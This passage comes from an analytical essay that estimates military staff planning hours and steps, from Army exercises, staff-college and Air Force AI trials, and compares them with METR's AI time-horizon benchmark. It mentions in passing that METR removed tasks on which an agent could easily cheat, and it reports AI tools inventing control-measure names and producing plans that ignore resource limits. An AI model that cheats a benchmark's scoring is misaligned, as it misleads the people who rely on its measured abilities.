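The third test is whether an error would affect anything else. Pitts gives the example of a unit that has to get through an obstacle belt guarded by an enemy anti-tank platoon. If the unit has an engineer company attached, breaching the obstacle is easy and the hardest part is dealing with the platoon, so the commander directs the plan at suppressing or destroying it. Without the engineers, the hardest part is the obstacle, and the staff may look for a plan that avoids it or ask for more help. One wrong line in the list of available units would therefore lead to the wrong problem statement, the wrong guidance and the wrong plan.

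The complete operation order and the matrix entry for the mortar resupply both pass all three tests, so the tests need a stopping rule. A practical rule is to stop dividing the work when dividing further would leave the next officer unable to use the output without going back to its author. The same criterion decided whether the three officers' document in the opening example was one task or three. A list of constraints usually meets it, but half an enemy assessment usually doesn't. The success rates have to come from the same level as the step count, because a rate measured on whole products can't be combined with a count of matrix cells.

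### Mission analysis, item by item

The table applies the tests to the 18-item list. The classification is a judgment and does not come from doctrine. An item counts as zero steps if it has no output of its own or repeats another item, and as two steps if it contains two kinds of work that fail in different ways.

| Item | Kind of work | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze the higher headquarters' order | Reading; results appear below | 0 |
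| Intelligence preparation | Calculation (terrain); judgment (enemy) | 2 |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | Extraction (specified); judgment (the rest) | 2 |
| Available assets and shortfalls | Calculation | 1 |
| Constraints | Extraction | 1 |
| Facts and assumptions | Extraction (facts); judgment (assumptions) | 2 |
| Risk management | Judgment | 1 |
| Critical information requirements | Judgment | 1 |
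| Information collection plan | Judgment | 1 |
| Plan for the use of time | Calculation | 1 |
| Themes and messages | Judgment | 1 |
| Problem statement | Repeats the risks | 0 |
| Mission statement | Judgment | 1 |
| Mission analysis briefing | Approval | 0 |
| Commander's intent | Commander's judgment | 1 |
| Planning guidance | Commander's judgment | 1 |
| Evaluation criteria | Repeats the risks | 0 |
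| Warning order | Extraction from approved products | 1 |

Of the 17 steps, four are extraction, three are calculation, eight are staff judgment and two belong to the commander. Themes and messages barely qualify, since most of the order would read the same without them.

*Extraction* means finding what a text already contains, so a reviewer can check the result against that text. The main danger is omission, because a list of extracted tasks doesn't show which ones are missing. Implied tasks are things the unit must do although the order doesn't mention them, such as securing the far bank before building a bridge. Identifying them counts as judgment because no text contains them, even though doctrine puts them in the same item as extracted tasks.

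*Calculation* has a right answer once someone has chosen the inputs. For example, if a column of 100 vehicles, spaced 100 meters apart, drives 40 kilometers at 20 kilometers an hour, the first vehicle arrives after two hours. The column is about 10 kilometers long, so the last vehicle arrives half an hour later, and an attack that needs the whole unit can't start until then. An officer who forgets the column's length will schedule every later event half an hour too early. The speed is an assumption, though, and a muddy road at night could double the time even if the arithmetic is correct.

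Force ratios, which compare friendly and enemy strength, have the same two parts. Pitts finds that staffs often work out one overall ratio and neglect the ratios at particular places. A brigade with nine companies against an enemy's three has the three-to-one advantage that planners commonly want. If only four of its companies can reach a bridge held by two enemy companies because of the terrain, the ratio there is two to one. An agent that computed only the overall ratio, even correctly, would miss the local ratio the commander needed. Pitts notes that the Army's planning tables call for 18 to one in urban areas, so the choice of table matters as well as the division.

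A reviewer can identify a defective answer to a *judgment* step, but there is seldom one right answer. Telling a fact from an assumption can take judgment. From the Green Notebook's *It's Time to Update the Military Decision-Making Process* (2020) proposes a further category, the *dependency*. "Fuel will be available" is an assumption, which the staff has to confirm or replace, while "our execution will depend on fuel" is a dependency, from which the staff can identify the other organization that can stop the plan. The proposal would lengthen the list again, although a good staff would have written down the fuel problem either way.

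According to the same article, doctrine does not require staffs to perform the sub-steps of mission analysis in a set order, but risk management has to come after the tasks, facts, assumptions and constraints, because those are the circumstances in which the risks arise. Several of the 17 steps can therefore start together, and the longest dependent chain may have only five or six steps, for example specified tasks, implied tasks, risks, mission statement, guidance and warning order.

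*Approval* does not count as a step because it is the judging that the second test refers to. When the commander accepts the mission statement at the briefing, the statement passes its check and the staff can go on. An evaluator should still record approvals separately, because they are where a person can catch an agent's error.

### Task networks and work sent back

Engineers who study human work have long drawn jobs as *task networks*, in which each task has a time and arrows connect it to the tasks that need its output. The Army Research Laboratory built simulation tools based on such networks well before language models. IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, simulates a network many times with varying task times and chances of failure to estimate how long the job takes and who becomes overloaded. C3TRACE does the same for command posts and adds the messages that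 pass between people. Army researchers have also described brigade staff work as 13 functions, covering the brigade headquarters and four of its supporting units, as a basis for training software.

A small network shows what this adds to a step count. The times here are invented, and one officer works on each task.

| Task | Hours | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A. List tasks and constraints | 1 | Nothing earlier |
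| B. Assess enemy and terrain | 3 | Nothing earlier |
| C. Draft the mission statement | 0.5 | A |
| D. Estimate the risks | 1 | A and B |
| E. Brief the commander | 0.5 | C and D |

The tasks take six person-hours in total. The longest dependent chain runs through B, D and E and takes four and a half hours. If there is a one-in-four chance after each briefing that the commander sends the risk estimate back, and the staff then repeats D and E, the expected number of repeats is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. Each repeat takes an hour and a half, so repeats add half an hour on average, bringing the job to five elapsed hours and six and a half person-hours. The network still has five tasks, but the staff performs 5.67 on average.

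Both counts are useful. The five distinct tasks describe the structure of the job, which stays the same however often tasks are repeated. The 5.67 performances determine the hours, and they give an agent more chances both to make mistakes and to correct them. Evaluators who time a real staff will observe performances, and they can identify the distinct tasks only if they note what the commander sent back.

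In the model, a second attempt takes as long as the first and affects only two tasks. Real revisions vary much more. If the brigade in the anti-tank example loses its engineer company at midnight, the terrain analysis and the list of constraints still hold, but the problem statement, the courses of action and the matrix must be redone. Before redoing anything, someone has to work out which products relied on the engineers. No manual lists this as a sub-step, but it passes all three tests because it produces a list of affected products, a reviewer can spot a missing one, and the rest of the revision depends on it. It may be the hardest step for an agent because it requires remembering why each earlier choice was made.

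Scott describes another kind of repetition, in which staffs without standard formats recreate their products each time they plan and the commander has to learn new layouts with every briefing. A record of the staff's hours would include this work, but it is not part of the planning problem, and an agent with templates would skip it.

### A division that never stops planning

Planning in some headquarters has no clear first or last step. A US Army division in combat holds a daily round of meetings, its *battle rhythm*, and the U.S. Army paper by Major John Harrell matches these meetings to the steps of the MDMP. A morning update serves as a small mission analysis. A plans working group develops courses of action, the commanding general approves one at a later briefing, and a fragmentary order goes out each day. An assessment meeting covers how the fight has changed, and the cycle begins again.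 The rhythm that Army observers usually see in large exercises has no meeting for course of action analysis, so counting meetings would give at least one step fewer than doctrine does.

The step count for a series of operations depends on how many runs of the seven-step MDMP are counted. In June 1944 the 9th Infantry Division assembled in Normandy after landing, moved forward through another division's lines, crossed a river and attacked a defended port city, all within about ten days. If a modern division did the same and each daily cycle counted as a full run, its staff would perform 70 steps. Harrell considers a full run every day unrealistic and thinks two days per run is a fair norm for a properly manned plans cell, which gives five runs and 35 steps. One run for each of the four operations gives 28 steps.

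The hours are as hard to assign as the steps. At any moment one part of the staff controls the current fight, a second finishes the order for the next one, and a third, the plans cell, plans the fight after that. If each fight lasts three days, the plans cell works on an order for three days and the second cell refines it for three more. The order takes six days from start to finish, but the division issues a new one every three days. Timing a single order would therefore give six days of planning, while dividing the calendar by the number of orders would give three. Neither figure measures the hours of work in an order, because each cell also attends the daily meetings and answers questions about the other fights.

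Harrell's main recommendation solves part of the counting problem. He wants divisions to treat each phase as a separate operation, with its own commander's guidance, measurable end conditions and orders. An evaluator can then start the clock when the commander gives guidance for a phase, stop it when the staff publishes the order for that phase, and apply the three tests to the products in between. The handover from the plans cell to the second cell would be the natural place to divide the work. Observers find that the plans cell often just puts files in a folder. Harrell recommends a face-to-face briefing at a map, which he says can take 15 minutes. He recommends it partly because officers who haven't seen the plan ask questions that its writers no longer think of. Under the stopping rule, a plan that needs this briefing is not a finished output when the files reach the folder.

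The phases also depend on one another. Planners of the river crossing have to assume where the division will be when the previous fight ends and how much fuel and ammunition it will have left. If that forecast is wrong, their order can pass every check against the information they had and still not fit the division's actual position or supplies.

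## Hours and people measured in exercises and staff-college experiments

Few people have timed a staff from one named product to the next, and fewer still have recorded how many officers were working. The closest records come from one training exercise, one staff-college test, a series of Air Force experiments and a 1998 simulation. None of these was designed for AI evaluation, so their hours need adjusting before they can be converted.

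### A brigade order in 23 hours

The 23-hour figure comes from three captains, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, who described their exercise for the Modern War Institute. They were staff officers in a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division at the Joint Readiness Training Center, a large Army exercise center in Louisiana. An AI tool listed the tasks, constraints and deadlines in the division's order, and the staff sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour of receiving the mission. In the twelfth hour of planning, a transcription tool recorded the plans officer's 20-minute spoken walkthrough. Thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

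If that order took the usual 23 hours, the staff had a draft before hour 13 and needed about ten more hours to finish. The captains don't break those hours down, but the staff presumably spent them checking the draft, completing annexes, and updating the matrix and timeline after each change. The staff also used AI for those updates. The tool saved someone from turning the walkthrough into a written order, but nobody measured how long that would have taken.

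Twenty-three hours meets the one-third/two-thirds rule only if the brigade had at least 69 hours, and the captains don't say how many it had. It probably had 72, since Garlick and Devine (2025) report in *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO* that observers at the same training center recommend that a brigade spend 24 hours of a three-day battle period on planning. On that schedule, the brigade finished its order an hour early. With 48 hours, the limit would have been 16 and the order seven hours late.

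The captains think their pace was much faster than most brigade staffs manage in such an exercise. But they had no second staff planning the same missions without AI, and they don't give the brigade's times from before it had the tools. The recommended 24 hours is only one hour longer than their 23, and it is a target rather than a measurement. A well-drilled staff or a commander who decides quickly could also explain the 23 hours. The captains care more about how the commander and planners used the hours, since they believe the tools freed time to think about the fight. That benefit may be real, but it wouldn't appear in the elapsed hours if the staff used the whole day either way.

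The 23 hours also include an unknown amount of checking. Section chiefs found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that a single such error could have led to a missed linkup, or to troops firing on their own side, had it reached a subordinate unit. They don't say how many errors there were, how long the chiefs spent looking for them, or whether any got through, so it is unclear whether AI reduced the staff's person-hours or only shifted them from writing to checking. The captains don't give a headcount either, so the 460 person-hours in the opening example assume a staff of twenty.

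### Fourteen students and two students

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test at the Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers and where Weist is an instructor and Kepley a student. A staff of 14 students carried out mission analysis by the standard method with minimal help from AI. Two other students produced a parallel briefing with AI agents that they built on Palantir Vantage, a data platform. One agent read the scenario and the manuals and wrote the running estimates, task lists and constraints. Another did the intelligence work, and a third combined their results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. A fourth turned all of this into slides without seeing the original scenario.

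| | 14-student staff | Two students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total | About 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Reported parts | 4.5 analysis + 0.5 slides + 0.5 rehearsal = 5.5 hours | 1 agent setup + 1 generating products = 2 hours |
| Person-hours from the total | 14 × 5 = 70 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Person-hours from the parts | 14 × 5.5 = 77 | 4 |

The separate times for the human staff add up to half an hour more than the total. Some of the slide work may have overlapped with the analysis, or the total may be rounded. For 14 people, half an hour amounts to seven person-hours, more than the AI team's entire effort.

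The AI team was thus 2.5 times as fast in elapsed time and used about a seventeenth of the person-hours. The second ratio probably overstates the AI team's advantage, because it assumes that all 14 students worked the whole time and counts a rehearsal in the students' total but not in the AI team's. The AI team's two hours also exclude any time the pair spent learning the platform, and no time is listed for checking the agents' output. Some of the setup hour might not recur on a second mission, though, since the agents' instructions could be reused.

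The AI's mission analysis briefing was also less complete than the human one. Weist and Kepley rate it at 60% "equivalence" to the human briefing, or 90% without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. The intelligence section scored 30%. If the overall score is an average over slides of equal weight, the map and diagram slides made up between a third of the briefing (if they scored zero) and half of it (if they scored 30%).

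The article names no judges and doesn't explain how they scored the slides or whether they knew which team had made them. The scale is also a problem because 100% means an exact match with the human products. Weist and Kepley found the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students', yet on this scale a better statement loses points for being different. The agents also omitted risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attributed to gaps in the instructions. A commander would regard that as a failed step, but it lowers the average for a whole briefing by only a few points. The 90% therefore can't be used as a success rate.

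The scores will also go out of date faster than the hours. The agents ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a stronger model might score very differently. The time 14 officers needed to do the work by hand doesn't depend on the model, so it is more useful for a conversion. If mission analysis takes 30% of planning time, as in doctrine, five hours of it would imply a planning period of nearly 17 hours.

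### Courses of action in seconds

The US Air Force has published more timings than the Army, though for much smaller pieces of work. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build AI tools for one kind of decision that air battle managers make, and the Air Force compares crews that use the tools with crews that don't. A *course of action* in these experiments is a solution to a single problem, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target, and is far smaller than those a brigade staff compares.

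Major General Robert Claude told reporters that in the second sprint, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is about 320 seconds per option for people and 0.8 seconds for the AI tools, a 400-fold difference. He added that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

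The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. It reports that the tools were about as accurate as people and that one adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true if the people also made many mistakes, but neither gives the human error rate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 50 minutes per problem, so the solutions are useful only if the tool also ranks them well.

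The third sprint did produce a human error rate. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable. The Air Force also describes the tools as "up to 90% faster," which would mean nearly two minutes, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

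Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems that spanned air, space, sea and cyber operations, put them under stress and allowed them one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of reading beforehand, which the human planners often misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could read them, and the one-minute figure excludes that preparation time.

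The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical people. For a human baseline, an evaluator would want the time a qualified battle manager needs to produce a workable course of action, but the 19-minute figure reflects only a roughly even chance of a viable one. An experienced officer might be faster, or might take longer and get it right. In the Air Force's own model of the process, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

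A follow-on experiment in May 2026 linked three of these decisions. The tools identified possible actions against a target, matched weapons to them and built the supporting plan. A captain who took part said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour by hand the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That is about ten minutes each, but it is one officer's impression after a week of practice on the scenario, and the Air Force was still analyzing its data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared. In a later sprint, the organizers measured crews in real time with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's public account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no times.

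| Work | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike option | 5 min 20 s | 0.8 s | 400 times |
| Courses of action for a multi-domain problem | 19 min | Under 1 min | More than 19 times |
| One complete tasking | 50–60 min | About 10 min | 5 to 6 times |
| Mission analysis by a student staff | 5 h | 2 h | 2.5 times |
| A brigade order | 24 h (recommended) | 23 h | Almost none |

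These rows come from different tasks, tools and people, and the last one has only a target for comparison, so they don't form a single trend. Still, the speedup shrinks as the job includes more human work, as expected. If a tool does a share *p* of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. By this formula, people still do a fifth of the old work at a fivefold speedup and two fifths at a 2.5-fold speedup. Applying the 400-fold figure to a brigade's 23 hours would give an order in about three and a half minutes, but the plans officer needed longer than that to describe it.

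### Hours officer by officer

*Use and Management of Digital Information by Army Aviation Battalion Battle Staff* (Howse and Cross, 1999) contains the oldest and most detailed count of person-hours. In March 1998, officers at an Army aviation course spent five days acting as the staff of an attack helicopter battalion, planning missions and then directing them in a simulator. After each planning session, each officer reported how many hours they had spent on it. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from those reports.

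| Staff position | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Executive officer | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Personnel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Intelligence | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Assistant, intelligence | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Operations | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Assistants, operations | 10 | 10 and 10 | 14 and 10 |
| Logistics | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Fire support | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| **Total person-hours** | **86** | **104** | **108** |
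| **Longest individual time** | **12** | **16** | **16** |

Planning a mission for one battalion took between two and three 40-hour weeks of work in total, although no officer spent more than 16 hours on it. An assistant battle captain, whose main job was the current fight, added three hours to the second mission and one to the third. All three missions came under the same base order, and the second did not require every step of the MDMP.

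Several features of the exercise could have raised or lowered these figures. None of the officers had served before in the staff position they filled, and most knew little about the new digital systems. Two members of the research team sat with the planners to help operate the equipment, and their hours are not in the table. The officers received less intelligence traffic than a real staff would, which made some jobs unrealistically light. They also did some planning after hours, when none of the ten observers was present to check their estimates.

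Howse and Cross found that staffs tend to use all the planning time available, and they concluded that planning time is not a reliable measure of a staff's proficiency. If officers had about a day for each mission and filled it, the similar totals for the three missions mainly reflect the schedule and don't show that the missions were similarly difficult. The same doubt applies to the brigade's 23 hours, which fall just inside the recommended limit. It applies less to the split between officers, because the personnel officer had as long as everyone else and still reported only two hours each time.

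### From a headcount to person-hours

Most accounts of staff work give an elapsed time and perhaps a headcount. A rough estimate of person-hours needs a third number, the share of that time that people really spent on the order:

person-hours = people planning × elapsed hours × share of time worked

The headcount should include only people who worked on the plan. The aviation staff began with twelve officers, but one left on the first day and the two battle captains did almost no planning, so nine planned the first mission. Multiplying twelve people by the longest individual time, 12 hours, would have given 144 person-hours instead of the 86 they reported.

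Even among the planners, working hours varied. If the longest individual time is used as the elapsed time, nine planners at 12 hours each could have worked 108 hours on the first mission, and they reported 80% of that. On the two later missions, ten planners at 16 hours each could have worked 160 hours, and they reported 65% and 68%. Across all three missions, the planners reported about 70% of the possible hours. This figure comes from one student staff's self-reports, but it is a better starting point than assuming that everyone works the whole time.

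Some of the remaining hours go to *coordination*, the time people spend keeping one another informed. A meeting takes its length multiplied by the number of people in the room, so a half-hour rehearsal for all 14 students takes seven person-hours. Other hours go to *rework*, when the staff has to discard something and do it again. At the US Army War College in July 2025, a team in a wargame asked an AI tool for a plan at an early stage. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the plan ignored resource limits and that the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan because the machine had approved it. If six people had been building on the plan for that half hour, they would have lost three person-hours before anyone began to repair it.

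Coordination and rework count toward the total staff hours spent on an order but not toward an estimate of how long one person would need. That estimate also leaves out hours in which several people read the same pages. In the staff-college test, for example, the calculation leaves out the rehearsal, uses the 70% share, and assumes that each student spent half an hour on the same base order.

| Stage | Calculation | Hours |
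|---|---|---|
| All 14 students, analysis and slides | 14 × 5 | 70 |
| Share of the time really worked | 70 × 0.7 | 49 |
| Repeated reading removed | 49 − (13 × 0.5) | 42.5 |

The five-hour mission analysis therefore took about one 40-hour working week of staff time. The total would be 63.5 hours if everyone had worked throughout and 28.5 hours with a share of one half. The uncertainty is more than a factor of two even when a report includes a headcount, which the brigade's report doesn't.

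One expert would still need a different amount of time. A single planner would save more than the table subtracts, because they would never have to explain the enemy assessment to the logistics officer or wait for an answer. But few officers know every field, so one person doing all the jobs would have to learn some of them first. The aviation staff's hours already include some learning, since its officers were all helicopter pilots new to their staff positions, but most had only one position to learn. One person would also need several days for what the staff did in an afternoon, and the enemy situation and the division's order could change in that time.

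Researchers could settle the question by giving one experienced planner and a full staff the same scenario, timing both, and having the same judges mark the products without knowing who made them. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for any step of the MDMP. Until someone does, the single-person figure is an estimate with a wide range. A trial could use the form that Howse and Cross's observers filled in, which recorded when each step began and ended, which parts the staff completed and who took part.

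### What staffs leave out

Observers' accounts suggest that timing a real staff often measures less than the full procedure. King watched 34 majors and other field-grade officers lead their staffs through the MDMP at the National Training Center in California. *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (King, 2018) compares doctrine with practice step by step. He finds that staffs keep close to doctrine when they receive the mission and when the commander approves a course of action, and deviate mostly in between.

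During mission analysis, each section hurriedly reads its own annex, builds its slides and waits. The operations officer is already drawing a course of action, often without regard to where the intelligence officer expects the enemy. In the wargame, the operations officer tends to overpower the intelligence officer and declare victory, or the intelligence officer doesn't resist. Staffs often skip the comparison of courses of action, and frequently they have developed or analyzed only one. King attributes this partly to lack of time but often to exhaustion.

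Waiting inflates the person-hours, because the headcount includes sections that have finished their slides and have nothing to do. Skipped steps reduce the person-hours, and a staff that took 23 hours may have spent none of them comparing alternatives. An evaluator who gave an AI agent all seven steps but used that staff's hours as the human time would make the agent's task look shorter than it is.

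Staffs have to do some of the missing work later, when it is harder. Pitts describes a command post that lost contact with its companies as they neared the objective, because nobody had planned to move it or to send a radio relay forward. The executive officer then had to move it at the worst moment of the fight. Anyone who timed the staff only until it published the order would mistake the skipped planning for efficiency. Pitts also thinks that inexperienced staffs spend most of mission analysis writing down what the commander already knows, so part of their planning time adds little to the plan.

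Grossman (1994) concluded in the RAND report *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center* that battalion staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans and managing the preparation for battle. His recommendations included more staff training at home bases and digital planning tools. The aviation staff of 1998 had such tools, though it was only beginning to learn them, and still reported about ten hours of planning per officer for each mission.

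Training conditions also distort the hours. School courses give students four to eight hours for a planning exercise, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that this doesn't reproduce the stress of planning in one or two hours. The warning concerns lieutenants and sergeants, but it may also apply to the staff college's five hours.

In the Army's large computer-simulated division exercises, according to Garlick and Devine, headquarters often change a brigade's mission less than twelve hours before it starts. The one-third/two-thirds rule would give the brigade under four hours to issue a new order. Brigade staffs in these exercises can implement the changes quickly, partly because they are well rested and the people playing their battalion commanders sit in the same room. Each player moves an entire battalion alone and has no companies or platoons to brief. In the field, the brigade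 would have to send the order over jammed radios to scattered units that had not slept, and the battalions, companies and platoons would each have to make their own plans.

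## AI time horizons measured on benchmark tasks

The exercise records don't show how good the finished product was, who worked on it, or how much of the time they spent waiting. METR settles these points before it times anyone. Each task in its published benchmark has written instructions, a place to submit the answer, and a program that marks it pass or fail. METR times one person working on the task, then later gives an AI agent the same instructions and generally the same tools.

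### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. About four people usually attempt each one. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in two, three and six hours and a fourth gives up after eight, METR leaves out the failed attempt and takes the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, which gives a human time of 3.3 hours for the task.

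Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen report that METR had no valid measurement of human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

To test an AI, METR connects the model to a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. After adjusting the scaffold on a small practice set, METR runs the agent six times on every task, for a total of more than a thousand runs. The marking program scores each run. Each run has a limit on time and text, and the agent gets no credit for finishing early.

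METR now has a human time for each task and a record of passes and failures. It fits a curve that gives the chance of success for any human time:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

*t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^b, so each doubling of the human time divides the odds by 2^b. With a large *b*, an agent would complete nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and almost none longer, while with a small *b*, success falls off slowly and the agent fails a fair number of tasks well inside its horizon. Statisticians usually write the same curve as log odds = α − β log₂ t, with b = β / ln 2 and h = 2^(α/β).

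Many of the tasks are variations on one another. They fall into 79 families, and the fit gives less weight to each task in a large family so that a dozen versions of one problem don't determine the result.

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, giving the agent a second attempt at everything raises the share it solves at least once from 50% to about 58%. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, the share would be 75%. A staff that reruns an agent after a bad draft should therefore expect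 only a modest gain, and an officer still has to recognize which draft is good.

### From 50% to 80%, and why not 99%

To find the task length for another success rate *p*, set the formula equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. The only unknown is the slope *b*, which can be calculated from any pair of published horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 25/137 = 0.182. Since 0.25^(1/b) equals 0.182, 1/b is 1.23 and *b* is about 0.81.

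A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, which is one reading of "a work week," would have an 80% horizon of 40 × 0.25^1.23, or 7.3 hours, if it had GPT-5's slope. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 h 17 min | 40 h |
| 80% | 0.18 | 25 min | 7.3 h |
| 90% | 0.067 | 9 min | 2.7 h |
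| 95% | 0.027 | 4 min | 1.1 h |
| 99% | 0.0036 | 29 s | 9 min |

The borrowed slope is a defensible guess. Fithian and Nguyen found that giving every AI the same slope predicted results better on 11 of 12 measures than METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each AI. But the 80% horizon is sensitive to the slope. It would be 4 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 10 hours with a slope of 1.

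A model with a 40-hour time horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about one working day at 80% success. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, later models would reach 40 hours at 80% in almost nine months.

The last row of the table helps to explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times. Broken tasks would also distort the result. One percent of 228 tasks is about two tasks, so two faulty marking programs could account for every failure that a 99% figure allows. When METR revised its benchmark in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 older tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow along a similar trend,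 but that doesn't give a starting value, so a commander who wants an order to be right 99 times in 100 has no measured horizon to rely on.

### The November 2026 update

The older benchmark had almost run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In January it contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval whose upper bound was more than twelve times its lower bound. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

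| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | Cotra |

All four figures are now out of date. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The reported work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra comes from this updated set. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, so the reported figure is at the upper end of what she expected.

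The growth rate has also changed. METR's first release, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019. Press accounts, including Newsroom America's, say the original plot showed about four months, but that is closer to the trend since 2023. The new update gives 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase per year. A rough check supports this figure. Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or ten and a half months at that rate, and METR first published a figure for Opus 4.5 eleven months before the update. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, however, so part of the agreement could be luck.

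The new set has longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human times are estimates. This is understandable, since timing four people on a week-long task takes about four working weeks, and some of them will fail. A figure such as "a work week" therefore partly reflects how long experts think the tasks would take.

The update's weakest results were on judgment tasks, which included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Models scored the arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," though METR staff found none of the designs useful. There are few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has found a similar gap between benchmark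 tasks and the work its own employees assign.

Of the 17 steps of mission analysis, seven are extraction and calculation, where a reviewer can check the answer. The work-week figure is reasonable evidence about those seven. The other ten depend on staff or command judgment. Nobody has measured a horizon in hours for them, and METR's few judgment tasks suggest that it would be shorter.

### Work that counts as one task

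METR's rule that a task must be one coherent unit determines which staff hours count as *t* in the formula. METR doesn't consider a thousand one-hour math problems a long task. It also excludes searching for needles in a haystack of ten million words, which could take one reader months, because many readers could share the search.

Listing the tasks in a division's order is a search of this kind. If the order has a main body and nine annexes, and an officer takes 20 minutes to read and mark up each, the list represents 200 minutes of work. Ten agents could each take one document, so the human time to enter in the conversion is 20 minutes plus the time to merge the lists, though all ten readings must be right. Merging is a separate small task because two annexes may word the same task differently or give different deadlines for it.

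One could object that almost any job can be split with careful enough design, and that the MDMP is such a design. The Army has spent decades deciding which section produces what. An agent given one cell of the synchronization matrix, with everything around it already fixed, would face a short task.

Whether a job counts as one task or several depends on how much work it takes to split. Someone can hand out ten annexes in a minute. But to divide a wargame among three agents, one for each phase of the battle, someone first has to say where every unit will be at the end of each phase and how much fuel and ammunition it will have left. The wargame is meant to produce those findings, so a split that needs them in advance saves no work. METR's definition covers this case because it excludes only work that people can split *trivially*. If a person has to do most of the thinking before dividing the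 job, the whole job is one task, and the hours spent dividing it belong in *t*.

For short jobs, the choice makes a moderate difference. On the 40-hour curve, the agent has a predicted 87% chance of completing the intelligence officer's four-hour assessment from the opening example. If the handovers are messy and the whole seven-hour chain counts as one task, the predicted chance falls to about 80%.

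### Whose hours count

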